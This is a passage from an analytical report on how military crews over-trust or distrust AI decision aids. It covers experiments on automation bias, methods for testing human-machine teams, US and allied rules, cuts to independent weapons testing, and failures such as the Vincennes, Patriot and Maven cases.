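Whether participants could check the answer explains much of the difference between the results. The cadets and Australian trainees had the evidence in front of them, so they could disregard the adviser. The Israeli participants could not see the target and had to judge whether to believe a source. When the researchers gave them more detail, they had something to assess besides the source, and the gap between human and machine advice closed. None of the three studies tested planning advice, which Pfaff considers much harder to verify, so they provide little evidence about how officers would review a course of action.

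Stakes also matter. Aversion in the Israeli experiment was strongest where a mistake would kill many civilians. Demanding more evidence in such cases is reasonable, and it counts as aversion only if people demand more from a machine than from an equally reliable colleague. The cadets, by contrast, were labelling pictures and were not told that a wrong answer would harm anyone.

Time pressure, by contrast, probably makes people rely more on the label. Some Australian trainees found the 20-second clips too slow and felt no urgency, so they had time to trust their own eyes. Someone with three seconds to decide may have to accept the label. The cadets had less time to look, but all of them did, so that study can't show how much the deadline changed their reliance.

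In both studies that included wrong advice, the advice was wrong about half the time. This design collects mistakes efficiently, but it rewards people for ignoring the machine. A crew that ignored software with 95% accuracy would look just as independent but do much worse. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest setting reliability at 80% in future experiments.

Participants also knew that nobody would die. A simulation may make them quicker to shoot because there are no consequences, or slower because researchers are watching. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the Israeli project as an experimental survey, which is a good way to test thousands of people but can't show how they decide ten hours into a shift. The American and Australian sessions lasted less than an hour, too short to reveal over-reliance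 that develops over months of reliable service.

### When better machines get less checking

Operators have fewer reasons to check a more reliable machine, so they may miss a larger share of its mistakes. Some researchers argue that this can make the more reliable machine more dangerous. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

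Other evidence also suggests that reliable aids dull people's attention. According to *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026), the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with a "very reliable but not perfectly reliable" aid did worse than people with no aid. The paper reports that people with the aid erred 55% of the time when it failed to report an event and close to 100% of the time when it gave a wrong instruction. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used either paper checklists or electronic ones with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, crews with the electronic checklists followed them more often and talked to each other less before deciding. This drop in discussion should concern a commander who relies on a second officer to catch mistakes.

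Programmers show the same pattern over a shorter period. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who had just seen an AI coding agent fail visibly were more likely to notice a hidden defect in its next piece of work. One correct result in between weakened the effect. The Australian trainees, by contrast, seem to have stayed suspicious after an error, but their labels kept being wrong.

It doesn't follow that a worse machine is safer. The table compares crews reviewing 1,000 recommendations.

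| Software and crew | Mistakes by the software | Caught by the crew | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% reliable, careful crew | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 90% reliable, very careful crew | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 98% reliable, relaxed crew | 20 | 4 | 16 |

With the better software, the careful crew lets fewer mistakes through, even though it relaxes and catches only a fifth of the software's mistakes instead of four-fifths. The very careful crew lets through three times as many as before. Upgrading the software is therefore most likely to backfire where people were already checking well. It can also backfire if success leads commanders to use the software more widely. If the relaxed crew reviews 5,000 recommendations instead of 1,000, it will let 80 mistakes through.

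The evidence that people catch a smaller share of a reliable machine's mistakes is thus stronger than the evidence that total harm goes up. But the remaining mistakes may also be the worst kind. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a model told to do one task may leave out a hazard it would otherwise have reported, and that high scores increase people's trust in the model but not its ability to report such hazards. Software told to count trucks might count them perfectly but not mention the ambulance parked between them, and an operator who has watched it count correctly for months is unlikely to look for one.

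Safety calculations often ignore this change in behaviour. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) defends moderately accurate AI by arguing that a team fails only when the person and the machine both miss a hazard. If a person misses 10% of hazards and a machine independently misses 35%, they will both miss only 3.5%. The calculation is sound if the person keeps looking as hard as before. If having the machine makes her miss 30%, the team will miss 10.5%, slightly more than the 10% she would have missed alone. The paper acknowledges that complacency could reduce the gain. It suggests using the AI as a simultaneous second check, not as a replacement for the person's own look, which gives her less reason to stop looking.

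Loss of skill is a slower problem. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that giving a person no job except approving a machine's actions is a "design failure", because attention wanes and skills fade until the operator can no longer supervise. The article does not measure this effect, but its argument fits the National Academies' findings on monitoring. The risk of fading skills is also a reason to have crews do some of the work by hand every week, even when the software would do it better.

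Handing only the difficult cases to people may not help if they see the machine's answers first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a system passed to people because its AI model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Showing people its two best answers raised their accuracy on the 46 but did not meaningfully raise it on the 76, where they adopted the model's wrong answers more than half the time. Shi and colleagues found much the same pattern. Software that refers a decision to an officer should let her form a view before it shows its answer.

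### Training on real errors

Training is the remedy armies try first, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. The West Point result is consistent with training helping but doesn't isolate its effect. A little training may even do harm. In the 9,000-person survey from which Kahn and colleagues drew their public sample, automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. A one-hour introduction to AI could leave soldiers more confident without making them any better at spotting an AI system's mistakes.

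Showing operators real failures should work better than general warnings, as the programmers' reaction to a visible failure suggests. But the effect on the programmers wore off quickly, and the Australian trainees overreacted, rejecting correct labels along with wrong ones. Both problems suggest that training should show the conditions in which the software fails alongside cases in which it works. For example, trainees might see it mistake an unusual camera for a rifle at dusk, then identify 20 ordinary cameras correctly in daylight. They could then learn when to doubt it, instead of doubting it in general. Occasional planted errors in later exercises would remind them of the lesson. Researchers could test this approach by giving half of a group of soldiers such training and comparing the two halves on new cases, including many where the software is right.

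### Judging first, and seeing confidence

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice has more direct support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises research on people before testing similar ideas on AI models, lists it among the methods that reduce over-reliance. It gives people an answer of their own to compare with the machine's. All participants in the West Point study decided first, so the method can't explain the difference between cadets and the public, but it may have lowered both groups' error rates.

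Judging first takes time, and an officer who has committed to an answer may defend it against good advice. Cole, the sergeant in the earlier example, follows 90% of the software's wrong advice and rejects 5% of its right advice. If judging first cut her over-reliance from 90% to 72%, she would keep about 14 more right answers out of the 80 cases in which only she was right. But she would lose that gain if her rejections of right advice rose from 5% to 13%, because there are 180 cases in which only the software was right. Any trial of the method should therefore count both how often officers follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

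Displaying the machine's confidence is easy and helps people when the figure is accurate, but it isn't enough. The doctors in the experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason saw a well-calibrated confidence level beside every diagnosis, and still accepted more of the wrong ones when their trust was high. The West Point cadets' response to the "extensively tested" label shows the risk of giving people a reassuring signal that no evidence supports. A display could combine the confidence level with the software's record in similar conditions, such as "right in 31 of 40 cases in dust", which an operator can compare with what she sees outside.

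The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions on a labelling task. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. Many approval screens let users accept a suggestion with one button but make them fill in a form to reject it. A designer can quickly fix this by making both equally easy and asking for reasons later.

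### Contrary evidence and help that adapts to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested whether an assistant could correct trust as it rose and fell. Besides the doctors, they recruited laypeople, who answered science questions. Each group had 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. If a participant rated their trust very low or very high on a ten-point scale after one case, the assistant changed its behaviour in the next. The table shows the effects in those cases, compared with an assistant that never changed.

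| What the assistant did | When | Effect on reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave reasons for its answer | Trust below 5 | Under-reliance fell 13–31% | Rose 10–19% |
| Gave reasons it might be wrong | Trust above 8 | Over-reliance fell 10–23% | Rose 8–20% |
| Made people wait ten seconds before deciding | Trust above 8 | Over-reliance fell | Rose |
| Displayed "AI is thinking" for ten seconds | Trust below 5 | Little change | No improvement |

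Choosing between reasons for and against the assistant's answer, depending on trust, worked better than giving only one kind. The doctors' accuracy fell when the assistant gave supporting reasons in every case, and the benefits shrank, and in one setting turned into losses, when it always gave opposing ones. People may stop reading a warning that appears every time. The results held when Srinivasan and Thomason replaced the simulated assistant with a real language model.

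This is the best evidence for any of these remedies, because the researchers randomly assigned people to groups and measured both under-reliance and over-reliance. A pause without new information also reduced over-reliance, so some of the benefit of contrary evidence may come from slowing people down. The pause is also much easier to build, since nobody has to check whether the contrary reasons are any good. A language model can make up weak reasons against its answer as easily as it can make up support.

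This method would be harder to use in a headquarters. The assistant depended on people reporting their trust after every case, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate trust well enough from behaviour alone. Officers are unlikely to rate their software hundreds of times a day. Unlike the participants, they also don't usually learn the right answer after each case.

An officer may distrust the software because it is failing, perhaps because an enemy has interfered with its data. Giving her more reasons to accept its advice would then push her towards the mistake. The experiment's rule depended only on how much people trusted the assistant, but a military version should also take account of the software's performance. It should offer extra support for its advice only where its recent record is good. When conditions differ from those in its tests, it should prompt the officer to look for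 contrary evidence, however much she trusts it.

A planning staff could use most of these remedies together. Its officers could write down their own view before seeing the software's plan, then look for one piece of evidence against the plan before approving it. An image analyst has less time, since a ten-second pause on each of 1,000 images adds almost three hours. Pausing only on the fifth of images where a mistake would do the most harm would add about 33 minutes. A crew facing incoming drones can't pause at all. Its members have to rely on what they learned in exercises about when the system fails, and their commander has to decide in advance which warnings they should act on without checking them first.

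## Testing the team before and after it is fielded

A commander who tells a crew to act on certain warnings without checking them needs evidence about that crew using that software. A vendor's accuracy figure describes only the software. In the earlier example, Sergeant Reyes did better with the software's help than the software did alone, while Sergeant Cole did slightly worse than the software alone. Testing only the software would have produced the same figure for both. The evidence also goes out of date, because developers update the model, the enemy changes its habits and operators check less carefully than they did in the trial.

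### From stored images to real operations

Testers can build evidence in six stages, starting with the cheapest. The table applies them to software that labels vehicles in drone images. The pass marks are illustrative, since the right ones depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone should set the actual marks before the results come in.

| Stage | What testers measure | Example of a pass | Who can stop the release |
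|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Errors and stated confidence in each condition, including dust and decoys | No more than 5% wrong in any condition | Government test lead |
| Interface | Whether operators can find the evidence, its age and the off switch | 19 of 20 operators do all three within a minute | Human factors lead |
| Operator with machine | Over-reliance, under-reliance, final errors and time | Fewer errors than operator or software alone, and no dangerous ones in 299 trials | Independent tester |
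| Full exercise | Performance with tired crews, jammed links and changed orders | The headquarters notices planted faults and can work without the software | Commander of the unit receiving it |
| Limited use | The same errors in real work, with a person checking every output | An agreed number of cases with no serious failure | Commander using it |
| Service | Changes in the model's errors, the enemy and the crew | Results stay within the limits set at release | Any commander locally, and the approving authority everywhere |

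A system that passes one stage may still fail the next. In DASH 3, for example, 97% of plans were viable, but this is only a first-stage result.

Some official requirements can be tested directly. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires an interface to make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. Testers can show trained operators a screen and ask them which actions are theirs. The directive also requires a weapon to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, to stop or ask the operator. In an exercise, testers can check this by jamming the radio link halfway through, which is the situation that the order in the casualty-evacuation story did not cover.

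Army Cyber Command is in the limited-use stage with its AI agents. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) describes staff watching agents do routine tasks while a governance board decides which agents may work unsupervised. In October 2026 the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that all the work still had a human in the loop. He did not say what standard an agent must meet to work alone. He also said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Nobody can check that much work line by line, so the board needs to know how large a sample the staff checked and how they chose it.

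### How many trials are enough

Suppose a failure means that the crew, using the software, labels a civilian vehicle as military. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 trials (0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495). A team that completes 299 trials without a failure has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 1%. If each operator does 20 trials a day, this takes 15 operator-days.

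| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Operator-days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 3 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 15 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 150 |

Even a good team will often fail this test. A team with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. A test that allows one failure needs 473 trials, and testers have to choose it before the trials begin. If they plan for 299 and extend to 473 only after seeing a failure, a team that fails 1% of the time will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

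Trials by the same person are also not independent, since an operator who misreads one camouflage net will probably misread the next. With 20 trials per operator and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, 299 trials provide about as much evidence as 103 independent ones, enough to show a failure rate below about 3%. Showing a rate below 1% would then take roughly 870 trials. For the same reason, testing 15 operators for one day provides better evidence than testing one operator for 15 days.

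The result applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If half the trials took place in dust, a test with no failures shows that the failure rate in dust is below about 2%, not 1%. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, only about 15 of the 299 trials test whether the operator catches its mistakes. Catching all 15 would show only that she misses fewer than 18% of the software's mistakes. A separate test with planted errors can measure how well she checks the software in far fewer trials.

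### When a better model makes a worse team

A new version of the software can make fewer mistakes than the old one while its users leave more mistakes uncorrected. Suppose a crew has learned that its software is good in clear air and poor in dust, so the crew accepts every label on clear images and catches 80% of the mistakes on dusty ones. The table compares two versions of the software on 500 clear images and 500 dusty ones.

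| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Software's mistakes in clear air | 10 | 50 |
| Software's mistakes in dust | 150 | 10 |
| Software's accuracy | 84% | 94% |
| Mistakes left after the crew's checks, clear air | 10 | 50 |
| Mistakes left after the crew's checks, dust | 30 | 2 |
| Total left | 40 | 52 |

The update removes 100 of the software's 160 mistakes, but the team's mistakes rise from 40 to 52 because the crew is checking the wrong images. If the crew learned to check the clear images instead, only 20 mistakes would remain. The update is therefore worth having if the crew hears what has changed and practises with the new version before relying on it.

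Testers can find this problem by running both versions on the same stored images and listing those that only the new version gets wrong. Directive 3000.09 requires tests after changes, using automated tools where feasible, to confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded". An automated comparison would find the extra mistakes in clear air, but it would not flag them as dangerous unless someone had recorded that crews don't check images taken in clear air. That record has to come from testing operators together with the machine.

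With weekly updates, repeating the 299 trials each time would take 780 operator-days a year, or about three people working full time. It would also conflict with Helfrich's wish to update an aircraft's tactics overnight. A sensible compromise is to decide beforehand which changes require which tests. A new map might need only the automated comparison, while a retrained model would go back to trials with operators, concentrated on the conditions where its pattern of mistakes had changed.

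These tests don't work if the vendor can change the model without telling anyone. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires contracts or other means to prevent companies from materially modifying an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It doesn't define "materially", so a contract should. The same provision stops a company from disabling the system, so a vendor that discovers a dangerous fault can only report it, and somebody in government must be ready to act on the report. The memorandum also calls for faster adoption of the newest models from several vendors, and each change of model would require more retesting.

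### What to log in service

Performance can also get worse even if the software hasn't changed. One cause is drift, a gradual change in the conditions in which the software is used, such as the first snow after it was trained on summer images. Enemies can also adapt deliberately, and operators can lose skills, which may go unnoticed as long as the software works well.

| Change | What to log | Warning sign |
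|---|---|---|
| Drift | Model version, sensor, weather, stated confidence, and the true answer for a random sample of images | Accuracy in the sample falls, or new images stop resembling the test images |
| Enemy adaptation | Place, vehicle type, decoys found later, and disagreements with other sensors | Mistakes cluster around one enemy unit or vehicle type |
| Loss of skill | Operator's first answer, time spent, overrides, planted errors caught, and scores with the software off | Overrides fall although the software's error rate has not |

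These causes need different remedies. Retraining the model on recent images should help with snow. If the enemy has learned to hide launchers under bus roofs, retraining may help only briefly, until he tries something else. The crew may do better to require a second sensor for buses. If the crew has lost skill, a better model could make matters worse by giving them even less practice.

Planted errors can reveal falling attention fairly quickly. Suppose a crew normally catches 80% of them, and its supervisors plant 20 a month and investigate if the crew catches 12 or fewer. They would investigate by chance in about 3% of months if the crew's catch rate were still 80%, and in about 87% of months if it had fallen to 50%. Supervisors need a reliable way to remove each planted error before anyone acts on it, which is easier with routine image analysis than with live targeting.

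Operational logs contain mostly what the software flagged, so supervisors still need the random checks of discarded images described earlier. It may take weeks to confirm whether the software was right. Until then, the commander has to judge its performance from indirect signs, such as more frequent disagreement between sensors.

### Studying people who change with use

An operator may behave very differently after three months with the software than on her first day. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with this. It defines four effects, each a difference between groups at the same point in time. The scores below are invented to show how the effects work.

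| Crew's past use | Software today? | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 80 |
| Never | Yes | 90 |
| Three months | Yes | 86 |
| Three months | No | 73 |

The immediate effect is the change when a crew first gets the software, here a gain of 10. The habituation effect compares experienced users with first-time users, here a loss of 4. Their sum is the global effect, a gain of 6, which an army would get from issuing the software to everyone. The skilling effect compares crews who have just lost the software with crews who never had it, here a loss of 7.

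A one-day trial would measure the gain of 10, but even a three-month trial might never measure the loss of 7, which matters most if an enemy can jam the link. With these figures, and assuming that skills don't recover during outages, the software improves results overall only if it is available more than 54% of the time (7 ÷ 13).

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to measure all four effects. Researchers randomly assign some people to have the software throughout and others never to have it. The rest start or stop using it on staggered dates. At each date, the researchers can compare people who have just started or stopped with the groups that never changed.

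A common alternative switches the software on and off at random from case to case for the same person. This can misestimate the software's benefit because earlier help also affects her unaided decisions. Suppose using the software half the time lowers her unaided score to 76 and leaves her aided score at 88. The trial would show a benefit of 12, twice the true global effect.

The staggered design splits people among so many groups that each estimate becomes noisier, and an air force may have only a few dozen crews to split. It also assumes that the software stays the same throughout the trial and that participants don't affect each other's decisions, neither of which is likely in a headquarters. Researchers could freeze the software version for the trial and assign whole crews instead of individuals, although assigning crews leaves even fewer units to compare. Wang and Baiocchi tested the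 design in simulations, so nobody yet knows how large these effects are in soldiers.

### What the rules required in 2026

Directive 3000.09 is the main American rule for autonomy in weapons. NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should change. A buyer should check for a newer text before relying on the 2023 version described here.

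The 2023 text requires realistic testing of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including against an enemy who adapts, regardless of how the Pentagon buys the weapon. The services must train operators and monitor whether changes in the system or its surroundings require more tests. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. These weapons need new approval if their algorithm, mission, target set or environment changes substantially.

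The senior review isn't required for weapons that engage only targets a person has selected, or for supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks by shooting at objects such as missiles and drones. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for other weapons in urgent cases. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the separate requirement for realistic testing still applies, at least on paper. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the reviews, according to DefenseScoop (2026), so outsiders can't easily tell how well this works.

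The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which leaves the status of planning software unclear. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which selects targets and directs weapons without further human intervention should count as an autonomous weapon. That would clarify the status of some planning software, but software that only ranks options for a person to approve could still fall outside the definition.

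Pentagon test guidance is uneven. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared department-wide policies with leading practices such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' feedback throughout. GAO found some of these practices in the rules for buying software and urgent equipment. They were largely missing from the rules for major programmes and for the "middle tier", a faster route for new weapons, which together account for most weapons spending. NSPM-11 gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for national security AI and called for an AI test range if Congress funds it.

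Britain's Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. The policy covers AI across the armed forces, not only in weapons, so a planning tool that falls outside the American directive would still come under the British rules. It calls for assurance throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations.

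The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls on states to test systems within well-defined uses and throughout their life cycles, and to train people in ways that reduce automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspectors, so its effect depends on what each country's own testers can do.

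### Fewer independent testers

The US office best placed to enforce these requirements, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has shrunk. It judges, independently of the services, whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, it also sets standards for collecting data after fielding and decides which changes need new tests.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law and to cut its civilian staff (GAO, *Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) puts the planned cuts at about 74% of staff and almost 80% of the budget. Testers need enough standing with the military leaders of weapons programmes to tell them that a system isn't ready, and the letter quotes GAO's finding that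 the office lost senior civilians who had put it "on more equal standing" with those leaders.

The office also watches fewer programmes now. It removed 94 of 251 from its oversight list in August 2025, according to an earlier letter from the Office of Senator Warren. That leaves about five programmes for each civilian post, compared with two before the cuts. The cuts also left more work for the remaining staff, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Coverage is lowest among the Pentagon's fastest-moving programmes. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to Scanlon's *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

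GAO concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight. Officials told its auditors that the loss of expertise raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would have caught before the cuts, but a smaller office is also less likely to find one.

By late August 2026 the office had also pulled its public reports from its website, which the Pentagon called a security measure (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). POGO, a watchdog group, found that the annual reports were still on the site on 17 August with only the links missing, and republished them. Removing links does little to keep the reports from a foreign intelligence service, but it makes them harder for a squadron or an allied buyer to find.

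### The case for fielding sooner

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also leads to deaths. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, October 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force who refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". CSIS adds that armies learn by using new systems. Ukraine's battle management software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and grew one application at a time as soldiers asked for more. CSIS warns that Russia is learning from autonomous systems in combat while the United States deliberates, although it also says that no country has yet fielded full autonomy on a drone.

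A week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised the opposite concern with Hegseth, warning that a rapid rewrite of Directive 3000.09 could endanger American and allied troops. He asked what would reduce the risk if the new version compressed testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. Congress has considered setting rules itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate draft and a less detailed House version that defers more to the Pentagon, and calls final passage uncertain.

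A rough calculation shows when testing a system before fielding it is worth the delay. Suppose a counter-drone system would prevent two casualties a week, so delaying it for a three-week test would mean six more casualties. There is a 10% chance that the system has a hidden fault, and the test would have an 80% chance of finding it. If the fault would cause 100 casualties before anyone noticed it in service, the test would prevent eight on average (0.1 × 0.8 × 100), which is more than the six from the delay. If good monitoring would catch the fault after 20 casualties, the test would prevent only 1.6 on average, and fielding the system at once would be better.

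The case for speed therefore depends on monitoring and on someone having the power to withdraw the system. CSIS accepts much of this, since it wants early experiments done in exercises, with performance evaluation and risk assessment. Cutting the test office while speeding up fielding weakens that evaluation. A base under nightly drone attack has good reason to accept a less tested defence, but a headquarters choosing planning software for next year does not.

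Fifteen operators can complete 299 trials in a day, but arranging realistic targets, jamming and data takes much longer. An army that keeps a test range and trained crews ready can therefore field systems faster without testing them less.

### The people between developers and users

Someone has to tell the developers that crews don't check clear images, and tell the crews that the new version makes more mistakes on those images. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, call the people who do this integrators. The paper is about AI advice on whether to go to war, but the job is much the same for software that labels vehicles. Unlike a systems engineer, who mainly makes technical parts work together, an integrator has to understand both the developers and the soldiers, who may understand little about each other.

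Integrators start work before the software exists. They explain to commanders what is feasible, for example at an outpost with little power, and give developers the background to build a suitable model. Konaev and colleagues want features that support trust to be included in the original requirements and then tested. In their convoy example, the driver needs to know what the system will do at an obstacle. An integrator would turn that need into a requirement that the system show the driver what it will do, and a test of whether drivers understand what they are shown.

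Later, integrators fit the software into the way a headquarters already works, train its users and pass their complaints to the developers. Müller and colleagues use Japanese naval codes in the Second World War to show what can happen when this is done badly. Japanese forces kept using the same codeword for Midway, which let American codebreakers confirm the target of the coming attack. Better training for the codes' users could have prevented this without changing the mathematics.

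People rarely notice integrators who do well, and they tend to blame the design or the user when something goes wrong. Müller and colleagues describe best practice but don't measure whether teams with good integrators perform better. Directive 3000.09 does assign many of the integrator's tasks, but it divides them among research officials, testers and the services. A contract or fielding order should name one person to keep the list of conditions in which the system works, the record of versions and the results of each test.

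That person should not also decide whether the system passes, because integrators usually want the project to succeed. They should, however, plan for someone else shutting it down. Müller and colleagues include emergency shutdown plans in the work that continues after release, since other parts of a headquarters may depend on the software by then. A unit can rehearse the plan by switching the software off without warning during an exercise and timing how long the staff takes to produce its next order by hand.

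## How human-machine teams have failed in operations

Armed forces relied on machines to help identify targets long before they used machine learning, and official inquiries examined two of the worst failures in detail. In both, the machine combined radar data faster than people could, and the crew had only minutes to decide what the results meant.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

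The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded its own data, so Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare the tapes with the crew's reports. The tapes showed the aircraft climbing steadily along its normal airway and sending a civilian transponder code. Crew members told the captain that it was descending, and one reported a military code. The investigators thought that crew member might have left his equipment set to the airport's position and picked up a military aircraft there.

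The Vincennes crew misread or misreported correct data from Aegis, and Fogarty's investigation concluded that under stress they had interpreted it to fit the attack they expected. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of harm from algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. Fogarty's findings support only part of that claim. Aegis had the right altitude and code, but classifying the aircraft was the crew's job, so there was no "civilian" classification from Aegis for them to reject.

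This was a failure of mutual understanding. The large screens showed the aircraft's position, but officers had to read its altitude as a number on a smaller display and compare readings to see whether it was rising. A jet climbing at 2,000 feet a minute gains more than 300 feet in ten seconds, so two readings ten seconds apart would have shown the climb if someone had been assigned to take them. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the inquiry and recommended work on the displays so that commanders would not have to look back and forth between them for vital data.

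Testers could have found this weakness in port by asking trained officers whether an aircraft was climbing or descending and timing their answers. On the day, one officer also warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. But the captain had less than four minutes to decide after first hearing of a possible threat, and a year earlier 37 sailors had died when the USS Stark failed to stop two Iraqi missiles.

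### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery mistakenly shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew. Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The Tornado's symbol on the Patriot screen indicated a missile homing in on the battery's radar. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the system's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because they covered the many types in use worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, which limited its view of other air traffic. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

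A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriots faced nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software misclassified one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms in addition to the nine real ones, making about three in ten alarms false.

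Crews trusted the system more than its performance justified, and the Army used it outside the conditions for which its automatic mode made sense. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many exercises, which was a clear warning, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The first shootdown was another warning. Commanders could not switch the batteries off because Iraq was still firing missiles, but they could have required confirmation from a second source before a crew fired at anything that might be an aircraft.

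Flight 655 might have been saved if the crew that shot it down had trusted their system's data more, but the operators who shot down the Tornado trusted their system's classification too much. A general instruction to trust the equipment more, or to trust it less, would therefore have prevented at most one of these accidents.

### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, covers much more of the work. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as describing how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. *Humans — not AI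 — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that Maven can suggest targets, and that language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it.

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people there were doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every US combatant command had licences by early 2026.

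The saving is probably real, but it is hard to say how much is due to Maven. Communications, drones and databases all improved in the nineteen years between the two teams. The count of 20 also leaves out the people who supply the data. Albergotti describes thousands who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists before a war starts. Their mistakes reach the 20, who have less time and fewer colleagues to catch them.

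A headcount also doesn't measure accuracy. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first reported in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Newer versions may do better, and identifying an object is only one step in choosing a target.

In the US-Israeli war on Iran, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had chosen many fixed targets long before, and several reviewers can work at once, so outsiders can't calculate the review time per target from the strike rate without knowing the number of reviewers. For example, 20 reviewers working 12 hours each could give each of 1,000 targets about 14 minutes.

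### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Sources who spoke to reporters about the American inquiry described the strike as an accident.

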